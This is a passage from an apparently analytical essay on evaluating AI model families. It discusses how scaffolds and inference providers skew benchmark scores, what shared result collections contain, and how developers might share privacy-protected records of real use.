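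Running every model in the same scaffold can still favour some families over others. Kapoor and colleagues tested models with two scaffolds on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites. Claude models did better with BrowserUse, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. The effect of a scaffold can also differ between models in the same family. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) report in *Every Eval Ever* that switching to Anthropic's Claude Code considerably raised the accuracy of one version of Claude Opus and lowered that of another on CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark that tests whether models can reproduce scientific results.

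Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do. A study of model families needs both, at least on part of the sample, because the standard scaffold shows what the model contributes and the developer's own product is closer to what a customer would buy. In either case, the scaffold must be the same on the benchmark and the real tasks, or the level gap will include the effect of changing scaffolds.

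The provider (the company whose computers run the model) matters even more for open models, which many companies offer. Epoch AI ran the same models on GPQA Diamond through different providers. A chart reproduced by The Decoder shows GLM-4.6, another Chinese open model, scoring around 80% with some of the 15 providers and below 40% with others. Much of this difference had nothing to do with the model's ability, because some providers refused requests during heavy traffic and others cut answers short. Epoch counted these errors as wrong answers in this experiment, though it normally avoids doing so. With one provider, gpt-oss-120b performed the same at all three levels of reasoning effort because the setting never reached the model.

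Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind an unchanged name without notice. Services that pass requests on to several providers may also supply versions of a model compressed to different degrees. If the benchmark runs take place in March and the real tasks in June, a replacement in between would look like a gap between benchmark and real-task performance. A study can guard against this by alternating the two kinds of task and repeating a small fixed set of questions every week.

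A study shouldn't always exclude results from faulty providers, because a customer who buys access to GLM-4.6 from one gets those results. The main comparison should use each developer's own service, or a provider that reproduces the developer's published scores. A separate comparison can then vary the provider to show how much of a family's apparent weakness comes from the companies that run its models.

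### Benchmark results that researchers already share

Researchers have made good progress on the benchmark part of the table. By May 2026, Batzner and colleagues had gathered more than 200,000 results in a common format, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with optional files for individual answers. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* introduces OpenEval, a collection of 10.7 million answers from 444 models. Kapoor and colleagues share the complete logs of their runs. Epoch AI's index of 264 models combines results on 59 benchmarks.

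Size alone doesn't make these collections suitable for comparing families. In Batzner and colleagues' collection, 98% of results lack any information on where the model ran, so they can't be corrected for the provider effects that Epoch AI found. Only 23% give the temperature, averaged over the 31 formats the results came in. Few models have results on the same items under the same conditions. Before Kapoor and colleagues' work, only two of the nine benchmarks they used had results for four or more of their models in a single scaffold. OpenEval has between 11 and 252 models on each dataset, so any one comparison has well under 444 models available.

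Individual answers can expose errors that an average score hides. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared each answer's score with the official record. On one reasoning test, a Pythia model's official answers were empty and had all scored zero, which an analyst with only the official average would have blamed on the model. The new run produced real answers and a low but positive score.

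These collections consist almost entirely of benchmark results. Batzner and colleagues' format works best for text tasks attempted by a single model and only partly supports human judgements, which the real-work part of the table would need. Extending the format would be much easier than obtaining the records of real work.

### Who holds the records of real use

Developers hold the conversations but often don't know how the work turned out. Anthropic's analysis of business use covers each request and response in isolation, because requests arrive with nothing to link them to earlier ones. When Claude checks an invoice, for example, the customer's accounts department knows whether the check was correct, but Anthropic doesn't. Employers therefore hold much of the outcome data that would serve as the criterion, usually in confidential systems, and a study would need agreements with both developers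 and employers.

Privacy limits what a developer can release. Anthropic leaves out any category with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five users, and its most detailed categories need at least 500 conversations from at least 250 users. Such rules protect users but also hide the rare behaviours that safety researchers most want to see. In a sample of a million conversations, a behaviour that occurs in one of every 100,000 would appear about ten times, too few to pass even the lower threshold.

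Aggregate rates are the easiest data for developers to share, but they would be hard to compare unless developers first agreed on definitions and on which model to use as the grader. Developers should also report rates separately by type and length of task, because one developer's users may include more programmers and another's more students. Even with this breakdown, aggregate rates can't remove the selection problem, because users of different models may bring different tasks of the same type.

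Conversations that users have agreed to publish avoid most of these problems, because anyone can run any model on them. Predictions based on WildChat were rough but useful for OpenAI's models, though WildChat contains little of the work people now give to agents. Sheahan and Carroll call for newer public collections that include long tasks and tool use. Consent will be hardest to obtain where the work involves an employer's secrets or a patient's records, so even a good public collection will underrepresent medicine, law and finance.

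In those cases, an outside group could write the grading instructions and sampling rules, and the developer could apply them to its own records and release only the totals. The outside group would need a way to check that the developer had followed the rules, such as supervised access to a small random sample. Developers already have some of the necessary systems. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) describes continuous daily sampling of conversations and a survey whose answers the company links to people's use of Claude without exposing individual conversations. A similar survey could ask users a week later whether the work had held up.

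Public conversations and private checks would be most useful together. OpenAI has measured how far predictions from WildChat conversations differ from the real rates for its own models. If Anthropic, Google and others did this with the same conversations and grading instructions, each could publish its prediction errors without releasing private messages. Researchers could then derive a correction from all but one of the developers and test it on the remaining one.
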